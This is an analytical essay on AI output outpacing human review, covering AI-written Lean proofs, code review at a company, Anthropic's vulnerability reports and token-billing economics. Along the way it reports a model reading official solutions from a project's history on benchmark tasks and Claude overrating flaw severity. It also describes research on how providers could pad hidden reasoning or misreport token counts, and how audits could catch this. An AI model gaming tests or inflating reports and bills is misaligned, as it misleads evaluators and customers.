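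For about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or roughly one in eight, the code never states the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but measuring the Lean code for these theorems leaves out at least part of the argument that a reader of the paper has to follow.

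Length is also a poor guide to difficulty. *Optimal Matrix Completion* (2026) describes a Lean proof developed with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. An early version had about 78,000 lines. The released version has about 3,400, after its author had the models remove unused material and simplify the arguments. This 23-fold reduction is slightly larger than the whole gap in the compression-debt study. A proof can therefore be twenty times longer than necessary just because it is a first draft. *UnderPar* (Chen, 2026) reports that agents automatically shortened a set of Lean proofs by 74%.

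The shorter matrix proof is surely easier to read, but probably not 23 times easier. A reader of the first draft could have skipped much of the unused material once she recognised it. Shortening can also make a proof harder to follow if it packs several steps into one line.

Automation can also make a proof look harder than it is, because the steps it generates lengthen the proof that Lean checks, while the reader sees only the call to the algorithm. Macbeth (2025) recommends proofs that consist of a few calls to standard algorithms, each with a precise purpose, and says that people find this style hard to write but easy to read. Macbeth had not seen many AI-generated proofs in this style, and OpenAI's proofs may not have the clear structure she recommends, even though they use automation often.

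Mathlib is also a demanding comparison. In a February 2026 discussion on the Lean community's Zulip chat, Joseph Myers considered the possibility that half the work on a Mathlib contribution comes after its author submits it. OpenAI's files did not go through this review. But reviewers' edits cannot explain a twentyfold difference if, as Barlark reports, later review and maintenance shorten human proofs by only a few percent over several years.

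AI-written proofs are unfamiliar partly because of how they name things. Aryal trained a simple language model on Mathlib's code and used it to measure how unpredictable other code was, in bits per token. Mathlib scored 5.15, human research code 6.67 and OpenAI's code 7.00. About three quarters of the gap between OpenAI and Mathlib came from the names of lemmas, hypotheses and definitions. Odd names slow readers down, but they are much easier to fix than a strange argument.

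There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI-written Lean code is harder to reuse, mainly because of its private lemmas and many unnecessary claims. The evidence that AI-written mathematics is harder to read still comes mostly from the accounts of people who tried to read it.

### Timing readers

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how much harder AI-written proofs are to read and reuse. In such a test, experimenters would randomly assign each specialist either an AI-written or a human-written proof of the same theorem. They would then time how long each specialist took to find a planted error, explain the main idea and adapt the argument to a slightly different theorem. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be a good candidate, since it now has simpler proofs than OpenAI's.

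In the 1980s, Letovsky studied how programmers understand code by analysing transcripts of what they said aloud while they worked on it. Similar transcripts of mathematicians reading proofs could separate the time they lose to scattered definitions and irrelevant citations from the time they spend understanding new ideas.

A buyer's cost to check a long proof could vary by a factor of twenty, depending on how much of it the reader can skip. Suppose a specialist charges $100 an hour and takes an eight-hour day to read a human proof, which costs the buyer $800. If her reading time grew in proportion to length, a proof twenty times as long would take her four working weeks and cost $16,000. If she could skip nearly all of the extra material, it would cost close to $800.

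The test would be hard to run on research mathematics. Anyone who has understood one proof of a theorem can't read the other with fresh eyes, so each theorem needs several specialists, and there may not be enough for many of the October results. Students would be much easier to recruit for a test on simpler theorems, but they might struggle with the proofs for different reasons than experts would.

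## What happens when output grows faster than people can review it?

Reviewers fall behind when enough work arrives at once, even if each review is quick. A team can review everything it receives only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available in that period (Naito, 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*).

Suppose a team receives 200 AI-written reports a week. Each needs half an hour of review, and the team has 60 hours. It could review 120 reports properly and leave 80 unread, or it could spend 18 minutes on each of the 200. The second choice looks better in a weekly summary because the team can say it reviewed everything.

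Suppose that 20 of the 200 reports contain a serious error, and that a proper review catches 80% of them. A team with time to review every report properly would catch 16 errors and miss 4. A team with time to review only 120, chosen at random, would catch about 10 and miss about 10. A manager who sees only the caught errors would see the weekly count fall from 16 to 10, and might conclude that the reports were getting better.

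Clearer writing helps by lowering L. If each report took 15 minutes to review, the team could read all 200 in 50 hours, the same gain as doubling the number of reviewers. But if the number of reports then grew by 30% a year, within about eight months the team would again have too few hours to read them all.

Naito proves a general version of this. If the work grows by a compound percentage each year and review capacity grows only by a fixed amount, the work eventually exceeds the capacity, however much slack there was at first. At 30% growth and with no further hiring, doubling the capacity delays that point by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the work delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth delays it much more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

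Clearer writing is more useful than this suggests, because a delay of several years matters a lot when AI changes month by month. Naito also offers the condition as a hypothesis and has not calibrated it to any real institution. The proof depends on review capacity growing by a fixed amount. If AI tools let people's review capacity grow by a compounding percentage too, at least as fast as the work, the team would never run out of hours. Much of the disagreement about a review crisis is about whether people can rely on such tools.

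Some institutions have instead limited how much people can submit. In 2026, arXiv, the website where many researchers post papers before peer review, restricted each submitter to two submissions a month. At that rate, one submitter would need about 30 years to post the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI put on GitHub in October.

### Why busy reviewers check less

The capacity condition leaves out timing. Work arrives unevenly, so queues build up even when a team has enough hours on average. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory to work out how AI changes how long work waits. In its model, people either do a task by hand or check an AI draft of it. Checking is quicker, but some errors get through and come back later as extra work for the same team.

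For a single reviewer, their formula for the average time that a task waits before she starts on it comes to:

**average wait = (tasks arriving per hour × average of the squared hours per task) ÷ (2 × share of time the reviewer is free)**

The hours are squared because a long task delays more of the tasks behind it and delays each of them for longer.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but one draft in twenty has an error that the reviewer misses and that takes six hours to fix.

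| Invented figures | By hand | With AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time per task | 60 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Average wait, with 10 tasks every 20 hours | 30 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Average wait, with 19 tasks every 20 hours | 9.5 hours | 4.7 hours |

AI saves 20% of the human time per task whether or not the reviewer is busy. If she has plenty of spare time, AI nearly doubles the wait, because the occasional six-hour repair delays every task behind it. If she is busy 95% of the time, AI halves the wait, because the time it saves eases her workload. A company that measures only the average time saved per task would not know whether waits had grown or shrunk.

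The queue also changes how carefully the reviewer should check. If ten drafts are waiting, spending ten more minutes on the current one adds a hundred minutes of waiting in total, far more than if none were waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a rational reviewer responds to congestion by letting more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unread and spending less time even on the risky ones. Some of the errors she misses then come back as repairs and make the queue longer.

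This strategy depends on whether the reviewer can tell which drafts are risky. Sloppy writing used to be a useful sign of sloppy work, but AI can write smoothly even when it is wrong. In the model, a more skilled reviewer catches a larger share of errors per hour of checking. A draft that makes its errors easier to see should have the same effect, so making errors easy to see is probably most valuable when reviewers are busiest.

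There is some evidence from patent offices that people become more lenient when short of time. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

### Cheap automation and expensive checking

Neither model explains why reviewers would fall behind. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation based on two costs. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether something worked. This opens a gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check.

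Suppose a company would gain $150 from a piece of analysis, but checking it properly takes $200 of an expert's time. The company loses money if it pays for the check, however cheap the analysis becomes. Once the analysis costs only $2 to generate, the company profits from using it unchecked, as long as other people bear most of the losses from any mistakes. Catalini and colleagues call tasks like this, which are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, the "Runaway Risk Zone". They point out that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds.

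Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of competent reviewers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer of the senior people it will later need as reviewers. Existing experts also help train their own replacements by writing down what they know. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots.

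Mathematics is a partial counterexample, because Lean can check a proof using little of an expert's time, and it won't miss an error just because the model that wrote the proof missed it. Checking can therefore take much less effort where someone can state exactly what counts as correct. For the same reason, Naito limits his argument to work that a program can't verify. Digesting a proof fits the two-cost model better, because it still takes people's time.

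The model also leaves out AI companies' partial control over how much work it takes to verify output. A company whose AI system wrote half as much, or showed more clearly which claims needed checking, would narrow the gap between output and people's capacity to review it without training any new experts.

### What happened at a company that doubled its output

Software companies are a good place to test these ideas because they record every change and every review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes they merged into the company's software each month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

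The company got there in the tenth month, with the average active developer going from 21.2 proposed changes a month to 44.3. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI's contribution was between a 1.5-fold increase and the whole doubling. The developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

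The company was also hiring or reassigning people, so the total number of changes grew even faster, to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review, and the changes were longer.

People reviewed more changes than before, but output grew faster. For every 100 changes before the target, there were about 310 by April 2026, while the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The number that people reviewed therefore rose from about 89 to about 211, and the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. AI reviewers covered much of the difference, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

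Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of changes, down from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer commented on around three changes a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

This is close to what Bartolucci and Vivo predict. Review slowed as the volume grew, and then the company sent fewer changes through careful review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Merging sped up again across the company because most changes no longer waited for careful review.

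The company roughly halved the share of changes that got a written human comment, without an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same part of the code than to propose a new feature.

This is the best evidence here against a review crisis, but people who value human review may not like one possible explanation, which is that the old reviews weren't catching much. A reviewer who comments on naming spends time on the change without preventing a fault. If most reviews were like that, replacing the reviewers with a program would save money at little risk. The AI reviewers may also have caught most of what people used to catch.

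Other explanations are less comfortable for the company. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, as in the example of the manager whose error count fell. AI also wrote a much larger share of changes in the last few months of the study, so slow-growing problems had little time to appear. He and colleagues therefore rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Their measures don't cover outages or how hard the code has become to maintain.

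Reversals also don't measure how well people understand the code. Programmers review each other's code partly to learn how it works, so that more than one person can repair it later. A company that used AI to check its code could check it as well as before while fewer of its employees understood it. The company might not notice until a system failed and it found that the person who approved the code had never read it.

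The company's average monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to about $19 per proposed change, which is less than twelve minutes' pay for a reviewer who costs $100 an hour. A routine code change at this company could therefore cost about as much to generate as to review, whereas the price of generation hardly mattered for the invented business report near the start.

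One company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports data on code review in the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. For changes with traceable AI involvement, the review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

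But weighting the figures by contributor removes that gap, so a small number of prolific people probably account for it. The review rate for the group the paper calls "fleet operators" dropped below 30%, but it was already unusually low in early 2024, at about 50%, before they had agents. AI seems to have widened an existing difference between people whose colleagues read their code and people whose colleagues don't. There is little sign that human review has collapsed for most contributors.

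Outside software, people have started to use the word "workslop" for AI-written reports, emails and slides that look finished but leave the recipient to work out what is wrong or missing. Workslop probably does waste time, but surveys can't measure how much nearly as well as He and colleagues measured code review. Offices don't log who read a report or how long it took, so surveys rely on memory, and people remember one confusing report more easily than a dozen that were fine. Recipients may also blame AI for a document that a colleague wrote badly without it.

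### Do slow releases show a review bottleneck?

If reviewers can't keep up, companies might write far more code without finishing many more products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a pattern like this among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared their work 21 to 30 weeks later.

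Developers who used every generation of coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced more than seventeen times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits, which are small bundles of related edits, and worked on 50% more projects. But they published only 30% more releases, the versions of a program that users can download.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of software production combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and neither substitutes well for the other. With the parameter values that best fit the data, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59% if people put in the same effort there as before.

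Human effort in this model includes much more than review, such as designing the software, testing it, coordinating with colleagues and deciding when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues infer the bottleneck from how the gains shrink at each stage, and they can't tell from this which of these activities is responsible.

The results for autocomplete suggest that review is not the main factor. The developers studied adopted GitHub Copilot in 2022, when it could only suggest code as they typed, and they accepted or rejected each suggestion themselves.

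| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

For autocomplete, almost all of the drop in the gain comes before anyone else sees the code, so colleagues can't have caused it. The gain has already fallen to 11% when developers propose their changes for review, and it is still about 10% at release.

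With agents, the gain shrinks from 65% more pull requests to 20% more releases. A review bottleneck would explain this, but so would fixed release schedules. A project that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year if its developers write twice as many features, and each version will contain more. The estimates for individual tools are also rough. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the increase for users of OpenAI's Codex was indistinguishable from zero.

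The company that He and colleagues studied also shows why the number of releases can be a poor measure of review. Its reviewers were overloaded, but the company kept merging nearly the same share of proposed changes. If review is a bottleneck and managers can bypass it, checking may become less careful without causing a measurable delay.

Demirer and colleagues also studied new apps. Apple's App Store was receiving about 100,000 a month by April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 before early 2025. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings by then grew from 79% to 86%.

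Those apps had already made it through production, so slow code review can't explain why few people used them. Many may simply be bad. People may also have limited attention for new apps and be unable to find the good ones among so many. The second explanation resembles DeMillo and Lipton's complaint about the 372 mathematical results, except that people can try an app in a minute.

### AI-found security flaws and the people who fix them

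The clearest case of AI output piling up for human review comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Partner companies search their own products, and Anthropic searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. Anthropic reports the flaws privately to the people who maintain that software, who are often unpaid, and tracks the results in a public ledger.

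*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), researcher Patrick Garrity compares the 217 fixes with Anthropic's total of 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure".

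Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 candidates is unfair to both Anthropic and the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) uses "candidates" for everything its model flags, before anyone has checked it, and most of these never reached a maintainer who could fix them. The 217 is also too low, because it includes only the flaws labelled as fixed in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's numbers with Anthropic's dashboard and found 629 reported flaws for which maintainers had released a patch, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may help explain its harsh reading.

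A contributor on the security site Openwall (2026) quoted an earlier version of the dashboard, and comparing the two versions shows how the backlog has changed.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers released patches at a faster rate than before, and the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, so patching doesn't appear to have stalled. But the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled, and attackers can exploit any that are real until someone fixes them. Some of those reports were recent, so a low patched share doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers were ignoring them.

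Review first became a bottleneck at Anthropic, which in May described human review of its findings as "the rate limiting step". By 8 October, Poireault reports, it had found more than 29,000 candidates and manually reviewed about 6,000, or roughly 21%. Anthropic then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort through the findings themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Sending these reports moved the checking from a company with paid staff to projects that often have none.

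For curl, a widely used program for transferring data, much of that checking was wasted. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that the project had published by early November, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. In May, Stenberg had already spent hours on five findings that the model had labelled as confirmed. According to VulnCheck, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

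Curl's figures may be compatible with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, because the two measure different things. Anthropic's figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, and Anthropic counts a finding as real even if it duplicates another or the maintainers decide not to fix it. Curl's figures cover one project, whose code people had already searched thoroughly, and firms may not have reviewed some of the reports it received. A true report can also waste a maintainer's time. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of its own other reports, so some maintainers had received reports of the same bug twice.

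Maintainers who can't read every report need to know which to read first, and Claude's severity ratings aren't much help. In a VulnCheck analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nearly every report is rated urgent, a busy maintainer can't follow Bartolucci and Vivo's recommendation to check only the riskiest ones.

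On 26 October, curl began accepting reports of low-severity and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of an "avalanche" of reports, according to Cornelißen. Only the few people whom a project trusts with secrets can work on a private report, so making reports public lets anyone help. This increased C in the capacity condition for the less serious flaws, but it also lets attackers read about them before there is a patch. Curl blamed the total volume of reports, from people and AI alike, so Anthropic's 45 reports were not the only cause of the change.

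Large companies seem to have coped better. Anthropic says that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic chose to publish these figures about its own partners, and they don't include how many flaws remained unfixed. But such a difference is to be expected, because Oracle benefits directly from safer products and can pay more engineers to fix flaws, while volunteers have no extra time for the same extra work.

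Better reports might help volunteers more than faster ones. Cornelißen's company runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws in open-source projects. Before the company sends a report, someone checks the finding and attaches evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. The company has an interest in advertising this, and it may have picked easier flaws than Anthropic did, or more responsive projects than the 680 Anthropic has contacted. Its method is also slow, because its staff do some of the work that maintainers would otherwise do.

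## Can a provider profit from work its customers cannot judge?

A maintainer who spends hours on a false security report at least learns that it was false. Someone who buys a long report or a difficult proof may never learn whether it was sound, or whether a cheaper one would have served as well. Economists have studied this problem for about fifty years, mostly among doctors and car mechanics. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence goods for expert services like these, which buyers may be unable to judge even after receiving them. Wine is not a credence good, because buyers can judge it once they drink it.

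### How a garage can cheat a customer

Suppose a car won't start because of either a minor fault, which costs the garage $100 to repair, or a major one, which costs $500. The major repair also fixes a minor fault. Only the mechanic can tell which fault it is. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses a similar example (the prices here are invented) to distinguish three problems.

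| | Car needs | Garage does | Garage bills for | Does the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Major repair | Minor repair | Either | Yes, the car won't start |
| Overtreatment | Minor repair | Major repair | Major repair | No |
| Overcharging | Minor repair | Minor repair | Major repair | No |

Overtreatment wastes $400 of work. Overcharging only moves money from the owner to the garage, but owners who fear it may put off repairs they need.

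Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that the garage's own interest can keep it honest if its customers are alike and at least one of two protections is in place. One is liability, which rules out undertreatment because the garage has to get the car running. The other is verifiability, which rules out overcharging because the customer can prove which repair the garage did, for example by asking for the replaced part.

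Even with verifiability, whether the garage does the right repair depends on its margins. If it charges $150 for the minor repair and $700 for the major one, it earns $50 on the minor and $200 on the major, so it will call every fault major. If it charges $150 and $550, it earns $50 either way and has no reason to lie. Customers who know the garage's costs can work out its margins from the price list and choose a garage with equal margins. Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that customers knowing these costs is a very strong assumption. With liability but no verifiability, one fixed price for all repairs has the same effect, because the garage can't earn more by exaggerating the fault.

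The remaining condition is commitment, which means that customers have the repair done at the garage that made the diagnosis. Customers in the model compare prices before they choose a garage, which limits how much the garage can gain from commitment. Without commitment, some customers may pay for a second diagnosis to check the first. When customers can verify the repair, the model gives the same honest result without commitment. With neither liability nor verifiability, the garage always does the minor repair and bills for the major one, and customers who expect this may stay away.

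People behaved less neatly in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), in which 936 participants traded as buyers and sellers in laboratory markets, with and without each protection. Liability made a large difference, but verifiability made little or none. Competition lowered prices, but sellers without liability still often provided too little. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before didn't help much either. However, these buyers couldn't find out how a seller had treated anyone else. AI customers can, so reputation may restrain AI providers more than it did these sellers.

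Evidence from real markets comes mainly from car repair and medicine. In medicine, economists debate whether doctors create some of the demand for their own services, which is called supplier-induced demand. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a finding that 10% more surgeons per capita is associated with about 3% more operations. They also cite research showing that the rate of caesarean births responds to how much more insurers pay for them than for vaginal births. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations.

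Some of these findings have other explanations. Surgeons may settle where people want more surgery, and doctors may be healthier than their patients or more afraid of operations. The caesarean result is better evidence that money matters, but a higher fee could also correct earlier undertreatment. Dulleck and colleagues point out that field studies can rarely vary more than one factor. They also cite research on heart disease in which combining diagnosis and treatment raised costs but sometimes improved patients' health. Fees clearly influence what doctors do, but it is much less clear how much of the extra treatment patients would have refused if they had known as much as their doctors.

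### How well AI meets the conditions

Under most AI pricing, providers bear little liability for wrong answers, because only per-task billing spares customers from paying for them. Customers billed by the token can use a test suite or a Lean check to find out that an answer failed, but they still pay for it.

Verifiability is weak too. Current models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers usually hide this reasoning but charge for it. According to *CoIn* (2025), the hidden tokens often account for most of the cost. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could exploit this by reporting more tokens than the model generated (overcharging) or by padding the reasoning with text that contributes nothing (overtreatment). Publishing the reasoning would not prevent the padding.

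Customers are less committed to an AI provider than to a surgeon who has started operating, because they can often put the same question to a competitor for a few dollars. In the garage model, a second opinion is wasteful because each diagnosis is expensive. A second AI answer is cheap, but comparing two long answers can take hours unless a program can do it.

Token billing breaks the equal-margins rule because the provider earns more on longer answers. Suppose a provider charges $40 per million output tokens and spends $20 per million on computing (the second figure is invented). It earns 20 cents on an answer of 10,000 tokens and $1 on an answer of 50,000. A taxi driver who charges by the mile similarly gains from a detour. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that the fixed part of the fare helps, because it rewards the driver for finishing the trip and picking up someone else. An AI provider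 could charge a fixed 50 cents per answer and sell the tokens at cost, so it would earn 50 cents on either answer.

They also note that a driver gains less from a detour at peak times, when other passengers are waiting. Similarly, an AI provider running at full capacity can't sell the tokens it uses to pad one customer's answer to another customer. A provider therefore gains most from padding when it has spare computing capacity.

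In the model from *Doing Less for More* (2025), customers can end up worse off as the share of honest experts rises, because they accept recommendations more readily, which gives the remaining opportunistic experts more reason to cheat.

### Billing two tokens as four

A provider could overcharge even for text the customer can see. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a model can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. Suppose it generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the charge for that word. The customer sees "Damascus" either way. Economists call it moral hazard when one party can gain at another's expense by doing something the other can't observe.

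If providers had to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, customers could challenge an implausible split of the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. They wrote a simple algorithm that splits some of the tokens further, checks whether the result is plausible and reports the true count if it isn't. On a small Llama model, this raised the bill by up to 11.2% when the model chose each token from the most likely ones with a combined probability of 99%, and by only 0.28% when that limit was 90%. Both tests used a setting that makes word choice quite random, which people sometimes use for creative writing.

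Competition could make the problem worse. A provider that halves its price per token and reports twice as many tokens collects the same revenue per answer while appearing cheaper.

They propose charging by the character. Suppose the price is $40 per million tokens and the average token has four characters. The provider would then charge $10 per million characters, and the eight characters of "Damascus" would cost the same however the provider split them into tokens. They prove that this is the only scheme that removes the incentive to miscount, provided that the total is the sum of a separate price for each token and every character is charged at the same rate.

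The provider can keep the same average margin but earns less on text with few characters per token, including many answers in languages other than English. With the same small Llama model, 92% to 94% of answers remained profitable.

Paying per character would stop one kind of fraud, but it wouldn't discourage long-winded answers, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. A provider would still earn more from an answer that takes longer to read. Customers also can't count the characters in hidden reasoning.

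*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes having a trusted outsider check the token counts. The auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's token probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would normally need to write exactly that text, and compares the estimate with the number billed. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1, rises when the billed number is above the estimate, and falls when it is below. If the score passes 20, the auditor flags the provider.

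Suppose a provider bills for one extra token on every answer, and each extra token raises the score by 5%. The score would pass 20 at the 62nd answer. An honest provider's differences average out to zero, so its chance of ever being flagged is at most 5%. In experiments, the method caught dishonest reporting within about 70 answers.

The auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which a company may not want to share, and the test doesn't cover hidden reasoning. *CoIn* proposes that a third party check the hidden reasoning separately by examining fingerprints of its tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead estimates how much reasoning to expect from the question and the answer. But *Token Inflation* (2026) argues that audits remain unreliable as long as the provider controls the evidence.

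This work shows that providers have an opportunity and a motive to overcharge, but not that OpenAI, Anthropic or any other named provider does so. In the token-splitting experiments, the researchers did the misreporting themselves, using openly available models. A real provider that tried it would break its own terms of service and risk its reputation, possibly for a gain of a few per cent.

### Honest bills for unnecessary computing

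A provider can also profit from unnecessary computing without misreporting anything. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two competing providers, each charging 25% more than its costs. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents. The better provider can run its model in two modes.

| | Low computing | High computing |
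|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Provider's cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| Value to the user after paying | $1.09 | $0.55 |

The user would be 54 cents better off with the low mode, but the provider earns 19 cents more from the high one. The competitor's best offer is worth 38 cents to the user, so the provider can choose the high mode without losing the sale. If that offer were worth 60 cents, the provider would have to use the low mode to keep the sale.

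The user in this example knows exactly how accurate each mode is. Users who couldn't judge accuracy would be slower to notice a better offer, so the provider could more easily profit from a worse one. From tests on open models, Artola Velasco and colleagues estimate that a market that charges for computing can be up to 19% inefficient, measured by users' and providers' combined gains. They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality, and the user always gets at least the value of the second-best offer. But this auction needs a reliable measure of quality, which buyers of credence goods usually lack.

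### What buyers get for more effort

Customers can often choose how much computing a model uses through an effort setting. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, call reasoning effort a credence good, because a customer who gets a correct answer can't tell whether a lower setting would also have produced it. To find out, they ran eight models at several settings on math, science and computing problems.

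More effort usually produces more correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved competition mathematics problems in 76% of attempts at low effort and 97% at the highest setting tested. On 44 software problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 61% to 77%, but the official solutions were still in the projects' history. Sol read them on 16% of problems at low effort and 75% at the highest setting. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59% at both settings.

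The clearest waste is on easy tasks. When a model could solve a task at every reasoning setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For Sol, the average cost of such software problems rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. On one set of tasks, Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as with low effort, because it took about four times as many steps.

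Models also fail some tasks at higher effort that they solve at lower effort. On 89 tasks that involved typing commands into a computer, raising Sol's effort from high to extra-high let it solve five tasks it had failed, but it also failed eight it had solved. Each of the eight models lost at least one solved task between its lowest and highest effort settings.

Sun and colleagues also examined 113 software tasks, with four attempts at each setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four attempts at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 from the high to the extra-high setting. Four of the five models lost 2 to 11 tasks between their lowest and highest settings, and the fifth lost none.

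These losses are poor evidence that thinking harder makes a model worse. Models' answers vary from run to run, and Sun and colleagues found that the reversals were about as common as expected by chance. A customer who ran the same model twice at the same setting would also see some tasks succeed the first time and fail the second. But buying the highest setting doesn't guarantee that a customer gets everything the cheaper one would have delivered.

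Customers who can check the result can start at the lowest setting and pay for the highest only if the first answer fails. On the command-line tasks, this policy raised Sol's success rate from 83% to 89% and cut the cost by 17%, compared with always using the highest setting. Some of the improvement comes from having a second attempt, and the policy cost more for half of the models on these tasks.

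The policy depends on a reliable check, such as a test suite. If the work is a long report, the customer would have to review the cheap version before deciding whether to buy the expensive one, and that review could easily cost more than both versions.

Most of the people who wrote the study work at Together AI, which sells access to open models. So at least one provider has been willing to publish advice that could lower its customers' bills.

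### How the price plan changes the incentive for length

Suppose again that the provider spends $20 on computing per million tokens. It can answer a question in 10,000 tokens or in 50,000, and the customer would accept either answer.

| Provider's profit on one answer (invented figures) | 10,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Per token, at $40 per million | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Flat rate, within the subscriber's allowance | −$0.20 | −$1.00 |
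| Per task, at a fixed price of $2 | $1.80 | $1.00 |

The long answer costs more to generate under every plan, but it brings in more revenue only under token billing. Under that plan, the provider gains from the long answer unless customers respond by buying fewer than a fifth as many answers. They might do that if a competitor gave shorter answers at the same price per token, because they can see their total bill even if they can't tell how much of it was necessary.

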